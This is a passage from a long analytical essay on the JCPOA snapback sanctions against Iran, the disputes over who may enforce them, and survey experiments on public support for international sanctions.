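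In July 2015 Iran accepted the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU. It agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of up to 3.67% (a bomb needs about 90%), and to admit more inspectors. In return the others would lift sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231 and, according to the UN summary of the meeting, set the resolution's provisions to expire after ten years.

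### How snapback works

Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any new sanctions. The negotiators therefore devised snapback, a procedure that restores the old sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. It has four steps:

1. A participant in the deal takes its complaint to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which has 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers or an advisory board can take another 15 days, and the commission can take a final five. The participants can agree to extend these periods.
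2. If the complaint remains unresolved and the participant believes that it amounts to "significant non-performance", it notifies the Security Council.
3. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

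A veto normally protects the target of sanctions. Under snapback, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto brings them back. Britain, France or the United States can therefore restore the sanctions alone, and Russia cannot use its veto to stop them.

All five permanent members and Iran accepted this procedure in 2015, so anyone who judges sanctions by procedure has a strong reason to respect the result. But outsiders can learn very little about the coalition's motives from it. If it works as designed, every request by a permanent member succeeds, as with the body in the earlier table that always follows the leader. Outsiders still have to judge whether the state that started the process was entitled to do so.

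### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The American claim in 2020 rested on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants". The other members replied that a state cannot participate in a deal it has left, and President Trump's order of May 2018 had announced the end of American participation. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, declined to take the matter further because there was no consensus. No other member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The United States could have vetoed one and claimed that the veto completed the process. In September Washington declared the sanctions restored, but the UN took no steps to enforce them. The Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

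By 2025 Iran had gone much further beyond the deal's limits. The E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025) cited IAEA figures showing that Iran had over 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, 28 times the limit, including 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60%. No other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level. The E3 had offered to postpone snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its stock and resumed negotiations.

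South Korea, as president of the Security Council, proposed the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September it received 4 votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) and 9 against, with Guyana and South Korea abstaining. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of Resolution 2231, which failed by the same votes. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, the sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. This was midnight GMT, so some documents give the date as 28 September.

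| | United States, 2020 | E3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in the deal | Left in 2018 | Still participants |
| Use of the dispute process | None | Began it in January 2020; Russia, China and Iran dispute this |
| Vote on keeping sanctions lifted | None | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstaining |
| Response of the UN's officials | Took no action | Told all members that the sanctions applied again |

The 2025 resolution received only four of the nine votes it needed, so the E3 did not need a veto. The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) cites the nine votes against as evidence that a majority considered Iran's conduct a threat that called for sanctions. This slightly overstates the majority's support. According to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Sierra Leone objected that the proposed extension set no concrete, timed steps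 for Iran, and Slovenia criticised both Iran's conduct and the attack on its nuclear sites. Still, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia had no part in the dispute and could have abstained, as Guyana did. Their votes are therefore better evidence of outsiders' views than the British and French votes are.

The enforcer's standing may not have been the only factor that decided the outcome. In 2020 Iran was enriching uranium to only about 4.5%, and the E3 hoped to preserve the deal until an American election that might bring in a friendlier president. Even so, governments that agreed Iran had exceeded the limits refused to let the United States punish it.

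### Whether a party in breach can enforce

Russia uses two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that a state that has left a deal cannot use its procedures. This follows from the resolution's wording, and it defeated the United States in 2020. The second, the clean-hands argument, is that a state that has broken a deal cannot enforce it, even if it never left. Russia's delegate used this argument against all four Western governments in March 2026, saying they had "stripped themselves of the right to invoke the snapback", according to UN Press' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

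The best authority for the clean-hands argument is the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia. South Africa governed the territory under an international mandate but had rejected the duties that came with it. The Court said a party that disowns or does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. Russia's foreign minister quoted this passage against the United States in May 2020. In a 1937 case, the Netherlands complained about Belgium's use of a canal lock while operating a similar lock itself. One judge reasoned that a state should not profit from another's breach while continuing the same breach.

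Neither precedent establishes a general rule. The 1971 opinion came after the UN had formally ended South Africa's mandate, and the 1937 reasoning concerned two states doing much the same thing. In a case about frozen Iranian assets, the United States raised the clean-hands doctrine and Iran opposed it. The Court noted in 2023 that it had never upheld the doctrine or recognised it as customary law.

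Resolution 2231 does not require a government to have kept its own commitments before it triggers snapback, the return of UN sanctions on Iran. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports the British argument that a participant only has to give notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance. A strict rule requiring compliance would make many agreements unenforceable, since members often hold back some of what they promised when another member cheats. But snapback lets one government act on its own belief, and no court reviews the decision. An outsider might reasonably want some protection against a government that wrecks a deal and then punishes the other side for leaving it.

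### Whether the Europeans broke the deal

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) accuses the E3 of going along with illegal American sanctions and keeping restrictions of their own that the deal required them to lift in October 2023. It also says they skipped the dispute process. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) made the same procedural objection on the day of the notice.

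The first accusation is the weakest. After 2018 the threat of American secondary sanctions drove European companies out of Iran. Iran lost most of the trade it had been promised, and a European payment channel meant to protect that trade completed only one known transaction. The E3 failed to deliver what Iran expected, but they could not order private companies to stay. The E3 also lost business when the French oil company Total gave up a large gas project in Iran and Airbus lost orders for about 100 aircraft.

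The accusation about the restrictions kept in 2023 is more serious. The E3 acknowledged that the deal set a date for lifting them, but argued that an unresolved complaint entitled them to stop meeting some of their own commitments. The deal does allow this if the complainant has used the dispute process, so both remaining accusations depend largely on what happened in January 2020.

The E3 say they began the process on 14 January 2020 and that the EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the deal, publicly acknowledged this the same day. The participants then agreed to take more time, and the Joint Commission met on 26 February. The Russian ministry replies that the commission never met to consider the complaint and that the process never began. It cites its own statements from that January.

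The E3 have the better evidence that the process began, because the coordinator, who was supposed to serve all the participants, confirmed it at the time. They are less convincing about how it ended. CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster, stresses that snapback is available only after the 35-day process fails. The E3's notice lists meetings and negotiations up to 2025 but does not identify when the process closed. An outsider could reasonably call five years of fruitless talks a failure, or could object that nobody was told the process was still running. Iran is also in a weak position to insist on the procedure, because from 2019 it cited the same part of the deal to justify exceeding the limits.

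Iran can fairly say it kept to the deal for a year after the Americans left. That makes the United States responsible for much of the deal's collapse, but it does not give Iran a civilian reason to enrich uranium to 60%.

The charge that the E3 acted out of self-interest is stronger if it concerns strategy rather than trade. Iran had supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine, and the E3 had already penalised Iran for sending missiles. They would have wanted to weaken Iran whatever happened to its uranium. The same charge applies to Russia, which defended Iran and bought its drones, and to China, which buys most of Iran's oil exports.

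### Enforcement during a war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June, although it had been negotiating with Iran. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. The E3 stressed in their notice that they had no part in planning or carrying out the attacks.

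The strikes cannot excuse most of the breaches in that notice, because the E3 relied mainly on an IAEA report dated 31 May, before the strikes began. They are more relevant to the main complaint since then, that nobody can verify where the uranium is. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November after the Board passed another resolution against Iran. A wider war followed on 28 February 2026. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reports that by November 2026 the United States had been at war with Iran for nine months and negotiations were deadlocked.

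Iran argues that it cannot safely admit inspectors while it is under threat. In a memorandum cited by Israel National News, it complains of having no assurance that information given to inspectors would stay out of future military plans. Iraq made a similar complaint in the 1990s, and it turned out to be partly true. But the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, says that Iran has also withheld access to unbombed sites, except the Bushehr power plant, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The agency has not said that Iran diverted uranium, only that it cannot rule this out. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that the agency's remote monitoring has found no sign of repairs at the bombed sites.

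The Council debated the sanctions in March 2026, days after the war began, with the United States in the chair. Russia and China tried to stop the meeting, arguing that snapback had never taken effect. The Council voted 11 to 2 to proceed, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Because the vote was procedural, a veto could not block it. China's delegate complained that the United States had joined Israel in attacking Iran before their latest talks had finished. Liberia's delegate said his vote reflected loyalty to the Charter and to the Council's own decisions, not political alignment.

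Russia and China could still block the work of the bodies that support the sanctions. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus and has had no chair since they returned. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that the dispute also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees. Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts, according to diplomats quoted by The National.

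On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) said little was likely to follow, because Russia and China could veto any new measures. Snapback had restored old sanctions but did not bypass the veto on new ones.

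Eight days later Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, with 11 members voting in favour and Pakistan and Somalia again abstaining. Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had existed only on paper for a year because the Council could not agree on its members. The veto therefore did not stop any investigation. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every state.

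About two weeks after the vetoes, the American ambassador told the General Assembly that Washington would work towards an "independent, multilateral panel" to report on breaches, according to The National. The team that monitors sanctions on North Korea is an obvious model, but a panel on Iran would face more distrust. Russia and China accept that the North Korean sanctions are valid but deny that the sanctions on Iran exist. The panel would also have the backing of the United States, which is at war with Iran, while no member of the North Korea team is fighting North Korea. Including experts from countries outside the coalition, such as Liberia or Colombia, would make the panel's findings easier to believe, as it would for the North Korea team.

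The dispute remained unresolved at the end of the year. On 27 October the Council again voted 11 to 2, with the same two abstentions, to discuss Iran, and Iran's delegate accused it of shielding the aggressor and criticising the victim. On 2 December Iran rejected the secretary-general's latest report on Resolution 2231, insisting that the resolution had expired in October 2025. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* reports that Iran also denied that the Council could lawfully meet to discuss it.

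The war does not seem to have changed many votes. The votes in March, September and October split identically, and the war was only days old at the March vote. Somalia voted with the E3 in September 2025 and abstained in 2026, but it had already shifted by March, and its only explanation was a call for balance. But the votes were about meetings and monitoring, and a government could support both and still think the war had made the sanctions unjust.

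### What governments did, as opposed to how they voted

The restored UN sanctions ban trade in arms and in nuclear and missile technology, and they freeze the assets of listed people and organisations. American sanctions prohibit buying Iranian oil, but the UN sanctions do not. China's oil purchases therefore defy Washington but are not evidence that China breaks the UN sanctions. Evidence of UN sanctions breaches is scarcer, and without a working panel most of it comes from the coalition.

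**China** voted for all six of the original resolutions and now says they no longer apply. In October 2025 CNN reported, citing European intelligence sources, that ships had carried about 2,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate from China to Iran since the sanctions returned. The UN's lists name the missile propellant ingredient made from this chemical but not the chemical itself, so China could dispute that the shipments breached the sanctions even if it accepted that the sanctions apply.

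**Russia** also voted for all six resolutions. In 2010 it cancelled a sale of S-300 air-defence missiles to Iran, worth about $800 million, and cited Resolution 1929, although the resolution's ban on heavy weapons did not clearly cover them. This is fairly good evidence that Russia took the sanctions seriously, though Russia was also improving relations with Washington, which had just lifted penalties on its arms exporter. In 2026 the American ambassador accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If he is right, the deliveries breached the restored embargo, but he gave the Assembly no proof that outsiders could check.

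India voted against Iran at the IAEA in 2005 and 2006. It was then negotiating an agreement with the United States on civilian nuclear trade, and the American ambassador in Delhi had publicly warned that the agreement might fail in Congress if India voted the other way. India has long said that it recognises only UN sanctions. Yet it stopped buying Iranian oil in 2019 because Washington had ended its exemption from American penalties, even though no UN sanctions prohibited the purchases. Its votes and its trade therefore fit self-interest better than a belief in the coalition's right to punish.

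**Turkey** voted against Resolution 1929 in 2010 but said it would carry the resolution out. It refused to treat the separate American sanctions as binding, and American prosecutors alleged that a Turkish state bank later helped Iran evade them on a large scale. Within days of the UN sanctions returning in 2025, Turkey froze the assets of Iranian people and organisations on the restored lists. It had little to gain from offending its neighbour, so the freeze is some of the best evidence that a government accepted snapback because the procedure was valid, although fear for its banks may also have played a part.

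### South Korea and the states outside the treaty

Iran's complaint of selective enforcement long predates the strikes. In August 2004, while the IAEA's Board was deciding what to do about Iran, South Korea told the agency that South Korean scientists had carried out undeclared nuclear experiments. In 1982 they had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium, and in 2000 they had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%. Before this disclosure, South Korea had refused inspectors full access to the laser laboratory.

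In November 2004 the Board called the failure to report these activities a matter of serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, so it did not have to report South Korea to the Security Council. It noted that the amounts were small, the experiments had stopped and South Korea was cooperating. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections at the time, later argued that the Board should have made the finding anyway.

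South Korea had produced less than a gram of material in a few experiments, while Iran had spent years building a plant for thousands of centrifuges. This difference in scale justifies a milder response to South Korea, but not calling one undeclared enrichment programme non-compliance and the other merely a concern, because the duty to declare nuclear material does not depend on intent. The Board took a fairer approach to Libya in March 2004, when it found the country in non-compliance over its secret weapons programme but praised its cooperation and reported it to the Council only for information. If the Board had treated South Korea the same way, Iran would have had less reason to claim that American allies are held to a different rule.

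States that never joined the treaty are harder to judge because they broke no promise. Israel is one of them, and it is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the Security Council unanimously called on it to put its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards. Israel did not, and the Council imposed no sanctions. In June 2025 Israel attacked inspected nuclear facilities in Iran, a treaty member, while keeping its own closed to inspectors. This helps explain why people who distrust Iran still take its charge of a double standard seriously.

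The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that export nuclear goods, even rewarded India. In 2008 it exempted India from the rule that a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status must put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. American officials, who had led the campaign for the exemption, argued that it brought more of India's reactors under inspection and recognised the country's record of not spreading weapons technology. Those are real benefits, but the exemption also let India keep its weapons and buy foreign reactors, while Iran faced sanctions for enriching uranium that it had put under inspection.

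## Experiments on which sanctions the public supports

The votes on Syria can't show how much authorisation matters on its own, because in real cases the coalition, the evidence and the cost of joining all change together. In survey experiments, researchers avoid this problem by describing a penalty to many people, varying the details at random and comparing the answers. If people who read about a large coalition support the penalty more than people who read about a small one, the coalition's size is very probably the reason.

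Most of these surveys measure support for a sanction, which is not quite the same as perceived legitimacy. Someone may support a sanction because it is cheap, or oppose it because it is expensive while accepting the coalition's right to impose it.

### What a conjoint experiment can and cannot show

Many of these studies are conjoint experiments. People usually see two hypothetical cases side by side, each described by a handful of features such as the number of countries taking part and the cost at home. They choose one, then repeat this for several more pairs. A computer sets every feature at random. To find the effect of coalition size, the researchers compare how often people chose cases with large and small coalitions. The other features cancel out because they vary independently of coalition size. The difference between these two rates is the average marginal component effect, which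 is the average change in the chance that people choose a case when one feature changes and the rest vary at random.

This average does not show how many people like a feature, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose 40 people in 100 always choose the sanction with the larger coalition. The other 60 choose the cheaper sanction, and pick the smaller coalition only if the costs are equal. If half the sanctions have a large coalition and half have a low cost, a large coalition raises a sanction's chance of being chosen by 50 percentage points in the first group and lowers it by 25 in the second. The average effect is +5 points, although most people prefer a small coalition.

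Comparing the effects of two features is risky because the result depends on how much the researchers varied each one. A choice between two sanctions shows which one people prefer, but not whether they support either. Outside the survey, people may never learn how many countries have joined the coalition, and they usually have feelings about the countries involved.

### Publics in the countries that impose sanctions

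Arı and Sonmez (2021), in *Human Rights Violations and Public Support for Sanctions*, a study that the Journal of Peace Research published in 2025, surveyed 1,009 people in Britain and 992 in the United States in July 2020. Each person saw five pairs of unnamed countries that abused human rights and said which one their government should sanction most. The main effects, in percentage points, were these:

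| Change in the description | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| 20 countries support the sanction, rather than none | +6 |
| 170 of 192 countries support it, rather than none | +15 |
| Low rather than high food price inflation at home | +4 |
| The abuse is torture or forced child labour, rather than limits on minority languages and religion | +25 |
| The country has never faced sanctions, rather than having stopped an abuse after earlier ones | +3 |

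The main weakness is that respondents had to sanction one of the two countries. However, Arı and Sonmez also asked how people would vote on each sanction in a referendum, and the features had similar effects.

Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko (2023), in *Enhancing Public Support for International Sanctions*, ran a conjoint experiment about the sanctions on Russia, with samples that matched the populations of Poland and Germany. Larger coalitions, lower costs at home and higher costs for Russia all raised support. Support also rose with aid programmes that could soften the cost at home and plans to replace Russian oil with sustainable energy. Both countries were already imposing sanctions because of a war nearby, so the results may not apply to a distant treaty breach that threatens nobody at home.

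The experiment can't distinguish between several possible reasons why people prefer large coalitions. Arı and Sonmez think people are more willing to pay their share when others are paying theirs. But a large coalition may also reassure people that the sanction is justified, as the information account predicts, or that it will work. Participants also didn't know which countries had joined, although this should matter on Thompson's account. A coalition of 170 must include many kinds of government, so part of the 15-point effect could come from variety rather than size.

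The British and American respondents preferred sanctions that hurt leaders and disliked those that hurt the population. When fewer than 10% of the target's citizens supported the abuse, major economic harm to the population lowered the chance that respondents would choose to sanction that country by 6 percentage points. When more than 90% supported it, the drop was only 3 points, though this difference is not very certain. Respondents were no more willing to accept higher prices at home when the sanctions spared the target's population. Their dislike of civilian harm looks modest compared with the outrage over the sanctions on Iraq, but the phrase "major economic harm" is much milder than the claim that half a million children had died.

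#### Preventing the next violation

The British and American respondents seemed not to care whether a country had given in to earlier sanctions. *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support* (Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson, 2017) found that Americans did care what a sanction would achieve when researchers told them. The study recruited about 1,700 Americans in January 2015 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person rated three proposed sanctions on a nine-point scale, in scenarios involving either a crackdown on a minority or an invasion of a neighbouring country.

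Support was about 1.2 points higher when experts predicted that the sanction would probably or certainly deter the target from repeating its behaviour than when they predicted that it was unlikely to. "Meaningful" rather than "imperceptible" progress towards stopping the current abuse added about 0.6 points. Deterring other countries added about 0.33, and severe harm to the target's economy added at most 0.5. Raising the expected job losses in the United States from 100 to 10,000 lowered support by about 0.9.

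Voters who think this way could approve of a penalty that comes too late to undo the breach, like the American bans on Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading. But no government can honestly promise that sanctions will "certainly" prevent another violation, so the experiment probably overstates how much support deterrence would get in practice. Heinrich and colleagues also warn against comparing the long-term and short-term effects directly, because they described the long-term ones in stronger words. They did not vary the size of the coalition, so their results can't show whether Americans would have accepted more job losses if more countries had joined the sanctions.

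#### Costs that people imagine

Support for a sanction depends on what people think it will cost, and they can greatly overestimate that cost. In April and May 2022, Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko (2026), in *Enhancing public support for international sanctions*, asked 1,152 Germans and 1,117 Poles how much a full embargo on Russian oil, gas and coal would shrink their economies in a year. The Germans guessed 14.2% on average and the Poles 12.2%. The researchers treated estimates of about 3% for Germany and 1% for Poland as accurate. Giving people the lower figure raised their support for the embargo by roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both countries. Adding a comparison with the damage from Covid-19 or with Russia's own loss made no further difference.

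The researchers then asked everyone whether they would do a dull number-spotting task to raise money for a group campaigning against Russian energy imports. The group received €0.20 for each page a person completed accurately. People who had learned the true cost were no more willing to do the task than anyone else, and no better at it. This may be because the group didn't appeal to them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat higher support in a survey as a readiness to sacrifice anything.

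### Publics in the countries that sanctions hit

Citizens of a sanctioned country may rally behind their government, although coalitions often hope that sanctions will turn them against it. Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit (2018) found that Israelis reacted to the EU's 2015 decision to label goods produced in the West Bank by becoming more hostile to Europe and more supportive of hardline policies. The researchers also ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents were likely to favour concessions only in the extreme case of a comprehensive boycott by a country they saw as a key strategic ally.

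A label costs a country little, so Israelis' reaction to the EU's labeling decision was a response to a public rebuke more than to economic pressure. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit also measured support for concessions, not whether Israelis saw the decision as legitimate. The two can differ, since a person may think that an ally has the right to stop trading and still refuse to give up territory.

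The backlash was far from universal in Hungary and Poland, whose governments the EU accused of undermining independent courts. For *In defense of international sanctions*, Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker surveyed 2,000 people in each country in March 2023. Each person rated five pairs of scenarios in which the EU would withhold money. The scenarios varied in the accusation, the number of EU governments in favour, the domestic opposition's position, the procedure and the amount withheld. About 46% of the Hungarian ratings and 43% of the Polish ones were on the supportive side of a seven-point scale. Among opposition supporters, 62% in Hungary and 71% in Poland blamed only their own government for the sanctions. Over half of government supporters in both countries blamed only the EU.

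#### Justifications and endorsements

Hungarians and Poles preferred sanctions for undermining the courts to sanctions for misusing EU money or discriminating against LGBTQI people. Blauberger and colleagues take this as evidence that appeals to broadly shared values make sanctions more acceptable. They cite a similar finding from Mikkel Sejersen's 2021 experiment in Venezuela, where people were more likely to see American sanctions as legitimate when the United States justified them by human rights than when it called their country a threat. Accusations of self-interest seem easier to believe when a coalition talks mainly about its own security.

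The best value to appeal to differs between countries, though. Blauberger and colleagues gave the same scenarios to people in Bulgaria, which had its own problems with corruption and the courts but was not yet a target. The Bulgarians responded best to the accusation about misused money. Years of argument over judges may have taught Hungarians and Poles to care about that issue, or at least to recognise it.

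Endorsements by people inside the country increased support for sanctions. Poles were more favourable when the domestic opposition backed the sanctions, and Hungarians were least favourable when the opposition was divided. In both countries, people preferred sanctions that followed complaints by local civil society groups to those that followed a European Commission report.

Support from other governments made sanctions more popular only up to a point. Respondents liked sanctions most when 20 of the EU's 27 governments backed them, and least when 25 did. Blauberger and colleagues suggest that near-unanimity made respondents feel the other countries were ganging up on theirs. If so, a large majority may alienate voters in the target country even if it reassures voters in the coalition.

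The results on procedure are weaker. A right to appeal to the EU's court raised support in Poland but made little difference in Hungary. Blauberger and colleagues conclude that people prefer equal treatment, yet they found no difference in support between sanctions based on a yearly report on every member and sanctions based on a report on one country. This counts against the fairness account, although a line about the type of report suggests selective enforcement much less strongly than Iran's complaint about South Korea does.

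#### A fine that people already knew about

Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcement and public opinion*, studied a real sanction rather than a hypothetical one. In July 2022, they asked 1,200 Poles about the fine of €1 million a day that the EU's Court of Justice had imposed on Poland in October 2021 for refusing to suspend a chamber that disciplined judges. They asked whether the EU's sanctions were justified, whether respondents supported them, and whether Poland should obey them and pay the fine, then averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. This score is a much closer measure of perceived legitimacy than a choice between two hypothetical sanctions packages.

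The average score was 4.4 among people who read only the basic facts. Others read an extra argument as well:

- Arguments that the procedure was fair, or that it was unfair, had no clear effect.
- Neither did warnings that Poland might leave the EU or that the EU could use similar fines to defend other rules.
- Polls showing that most Poles valued the rule of law and independent courts raised the score by 0.29, which could still be chance. Among people who had understood the text, the increase was 0.39 and less likely to be chance.

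The effect of the polls was no longer statistically significant after controlling for party support and attitudes to the EU, and it appeared mainly among people already inclined to accept the fine. The polls also showed support for the rule of law and for making EU money conditional on it, not for this fine. So the study does not show that people accept a penalty once they learn that their neighbours accept it.

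Prior loyalties mattered far more than arguments about procedure. People with an exclusively national identity or little attachment to the rule of law scored about 2 points lower than the rest. Nearly half the sample felt they already knew enough about the case, so they may have learned little from another paragraph. This could explain why a right of appeal helped in the Polish conjoint experiment while the arguments failed here. Participants in the conjoint experiment were choosing between possible procedures, whereas the fine was part of a dispute in which most people had already taken sides.

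Pospieszna, Onderco and van der Veer (2024), in *Comparing public attitudes towards internal and external EU sanctions*, also ran an experiment in Poland, on EU sanctions against members, non-members and Poland itself. According to Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko's summary, trust in institutions and satisfaction with democracy helped to explain support. A coalition can do little about either in the middle of a crisis, so it might do better to explain its procedure before a dispute becomes partisan.

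### Whether it matters that the target broke a law

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied what people in the United States and 25 other countries thought their governments should do about countries that pollute. Few wanted their country to cut its use of fossil fuels only if others did the same. But many supported economic sanctions on polluting countries and were willing to shame them publicly, especially when those countries were violating a treaty. Since the pollution does the same damage whether or not it violates a treaty, the broken promise seems to give people an additional reason to punish the polluter.

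Tonya Putnam and Jacob Shapiro (2017) asked American voters a similar question in September 2007, about a foreign government that used forced labour. Their results suggest that an appeal to international law can make voters more willing to punish such a government. Arı and Sonmez note that the experiment also varied how bad the workers' conditions were, and that higher costs to Americans reduced support for sanctions.

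The other experiments suggest that a breach of law is not enough by itself to win public support for sanctions. Heinrich and colleagues found little difference in support between punishing an invasion, which breaks the UN Charter, and punishing a crackdown at home. In Britain and the United States, the type of abuse changed people's choices, in some cases by 25 points or more, although human rights law protects both free expression and freedom from torture. People seem to consider how bad the conduct was before they consider which rule it broke. This could make it harder to win support for enforcing treaties that ban preparations for harm, such as undeclared enrichment, because the violation has not yet hurt anyone. Tingley and Tomz's result is encouraging, since no single polluter visibly harms any particular person either.

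### Why UN approval raises support

The experiments that try to explain the effect of UN approval are about war, not sanctions. Americans might value UN approval because it makes a war lawful, signals that other countries will share the burden, or gives them a second opinion on their president's judgement.

Mikulaschek (2017), in *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions*, gave a national sample of Americans two scenarios, an invasion and a genocide, and varied whether the Security Council was unanimous or divided. Unanimous approval raised support for American military action by 6 to 10 points compared with approval despite open dissent. It also made people less likely to blame their own government for unexpected difficulties. These effects came from people who had at least some trust in the Council.

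Respect for law can't explain this gap, because a resolution that passes with ten votes binds states just as much as one that passes with fifteen. Burden-sharing might explain it, since a united Council suggests more help. The role of trust fits the information account better, because people take a second opinion seriously only from someone whose judgement they trust. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011). Endorsement by an international organisation made the most difference to Americans who lacked confidence in the president but valued the organisation.

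Governments act as if they know this. Mikulaschek calculates that the Security Council adopted 89% of its resolutions unanimously between 1989 and 2014, although its rules do not require unanimity. People who knew how the sponsors of Resolution 731 on Libya had timed the vote would have had less reason to be impressed that it was unanimous.

These reasons probably carry different weight for sanctions than for war. Legality should matter less, because many sanctions are lawful without authorisation. Burden-sharing should matter more, because a country that stays out of an embargo can sell the target whatever the coalition withholds, while one that stays out of a war merely fails to help.

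### Publics outside the quarrel

Most of these experiments surveyed people in countries that impose sanctions or are subject to them. The evidence includes very few people from countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa, where public acceptance is most in doubt. British voters choosing between sanctions more or less take for granted their own government's right to impose them, but Indian voters may not.

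The closest evidence comes from Turkey, where Zarpli (2024) tested whether economic interests and shared identity affect public support for sanctions on China over its repression of the Uyghurs. The results partly supported both ideas. The Turkish public counts as a third party because Turkey was neither a target nor part of the Western coalition that had penalised China over the issue in 2021. But it is an unusual third party, because the Uyghurs, like Turks, are mostly Muslim and speak a Turkic language. Chu's Egyptian respondents are another outside public, though his research concerned military intervention.

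Results from the coalition's own voters may not hold in countries outside it. Germans may take a long list of participating countries as a sign that others are sharing the cost, while Brazilians may see rich countries uniting to protect their own interests, much as Hungarians and Poles apparently saw 25 of 27 governments. An experiment could test this by asking people in an uninvolved country whether their government should join, stay out or keep trading with the target. It would vary which countries had joined, whether the UN had approved, and how much cheap oil was on offer. If UN approval persuaded people to give up the oil, self-interest could not fully explain how third parties behave.

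## Experiments on how people judge those who punish

Critics who accuse a coalition of self-interest can mean three different things. They may mean that it profits from the penalty, as many Japanese said of Congress in 1987; that it punishes selectively, as Iran argues when it compares its treatment with South Korea's; or that it broke the rule itself, as Russia says of the Europeans who restored the sanctions on Iran. Any of these charges can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence: trade figures for profit, a comparison of similar violators for selective enforcement, and the coalition's own record for rule-breaking. Researchers have run good experiments on profit and rule-breaking, but hardly any on selective enforcement.

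### Reminding the accuser of its own record

In a 2024 article in International Organization, Chow and Levin tested how Americans respond to "whataboutism", the practice of answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own misdeeds. For example, when Belarus forced down a Ryanair airliner in May 2021 to arrest a dissident, Russia brought up the Bolivian president's plane, which had to land in Vienna in 2013 because Washington suspected that the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden was aboard.

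In August and September 2021 Chow and Levin surveyed 2,452 American adults, who each read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gives $60 million to an opposition candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a government holds refugees in overcrowded, violent camps and plans to deport them, including children travelling alone. The culprit was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In both stories the United States condemns the conduct and promises to punish it.

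The accused government then declined to comment, denied the accusation or accused the United States of double standards. The last reply came in three versions, which recalled recent American conduct of the same kind, similar conduct from decades ago, or the torture of suspected terrorists, which was unrelated to either story. These were the effects, in percentage points, compared with no comment:

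| American misdeed recalled | Approval of the American position | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated | −7 | No clear change |

Chow and Levin expected the reminder to do more damage when it came from a friendly country, but the accuser's identity made little difference. When Russia made the accusation, a reminder of recent, similar conduct lowered approval by 21 points and support for sanctions by 12. When Germany made it, the drops were 22 and 8 points. The effects looked smaller for Turkey, perhaps because respondents already knew about its part in the Syrian refugee crisis. Chow and Levin suggest that people can judge a fact about their own country without trusting whoever mentions it. However, the stories said independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation. Real governments can't count on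 such confirmation, and it may have removed the main reason to care who was speaking.

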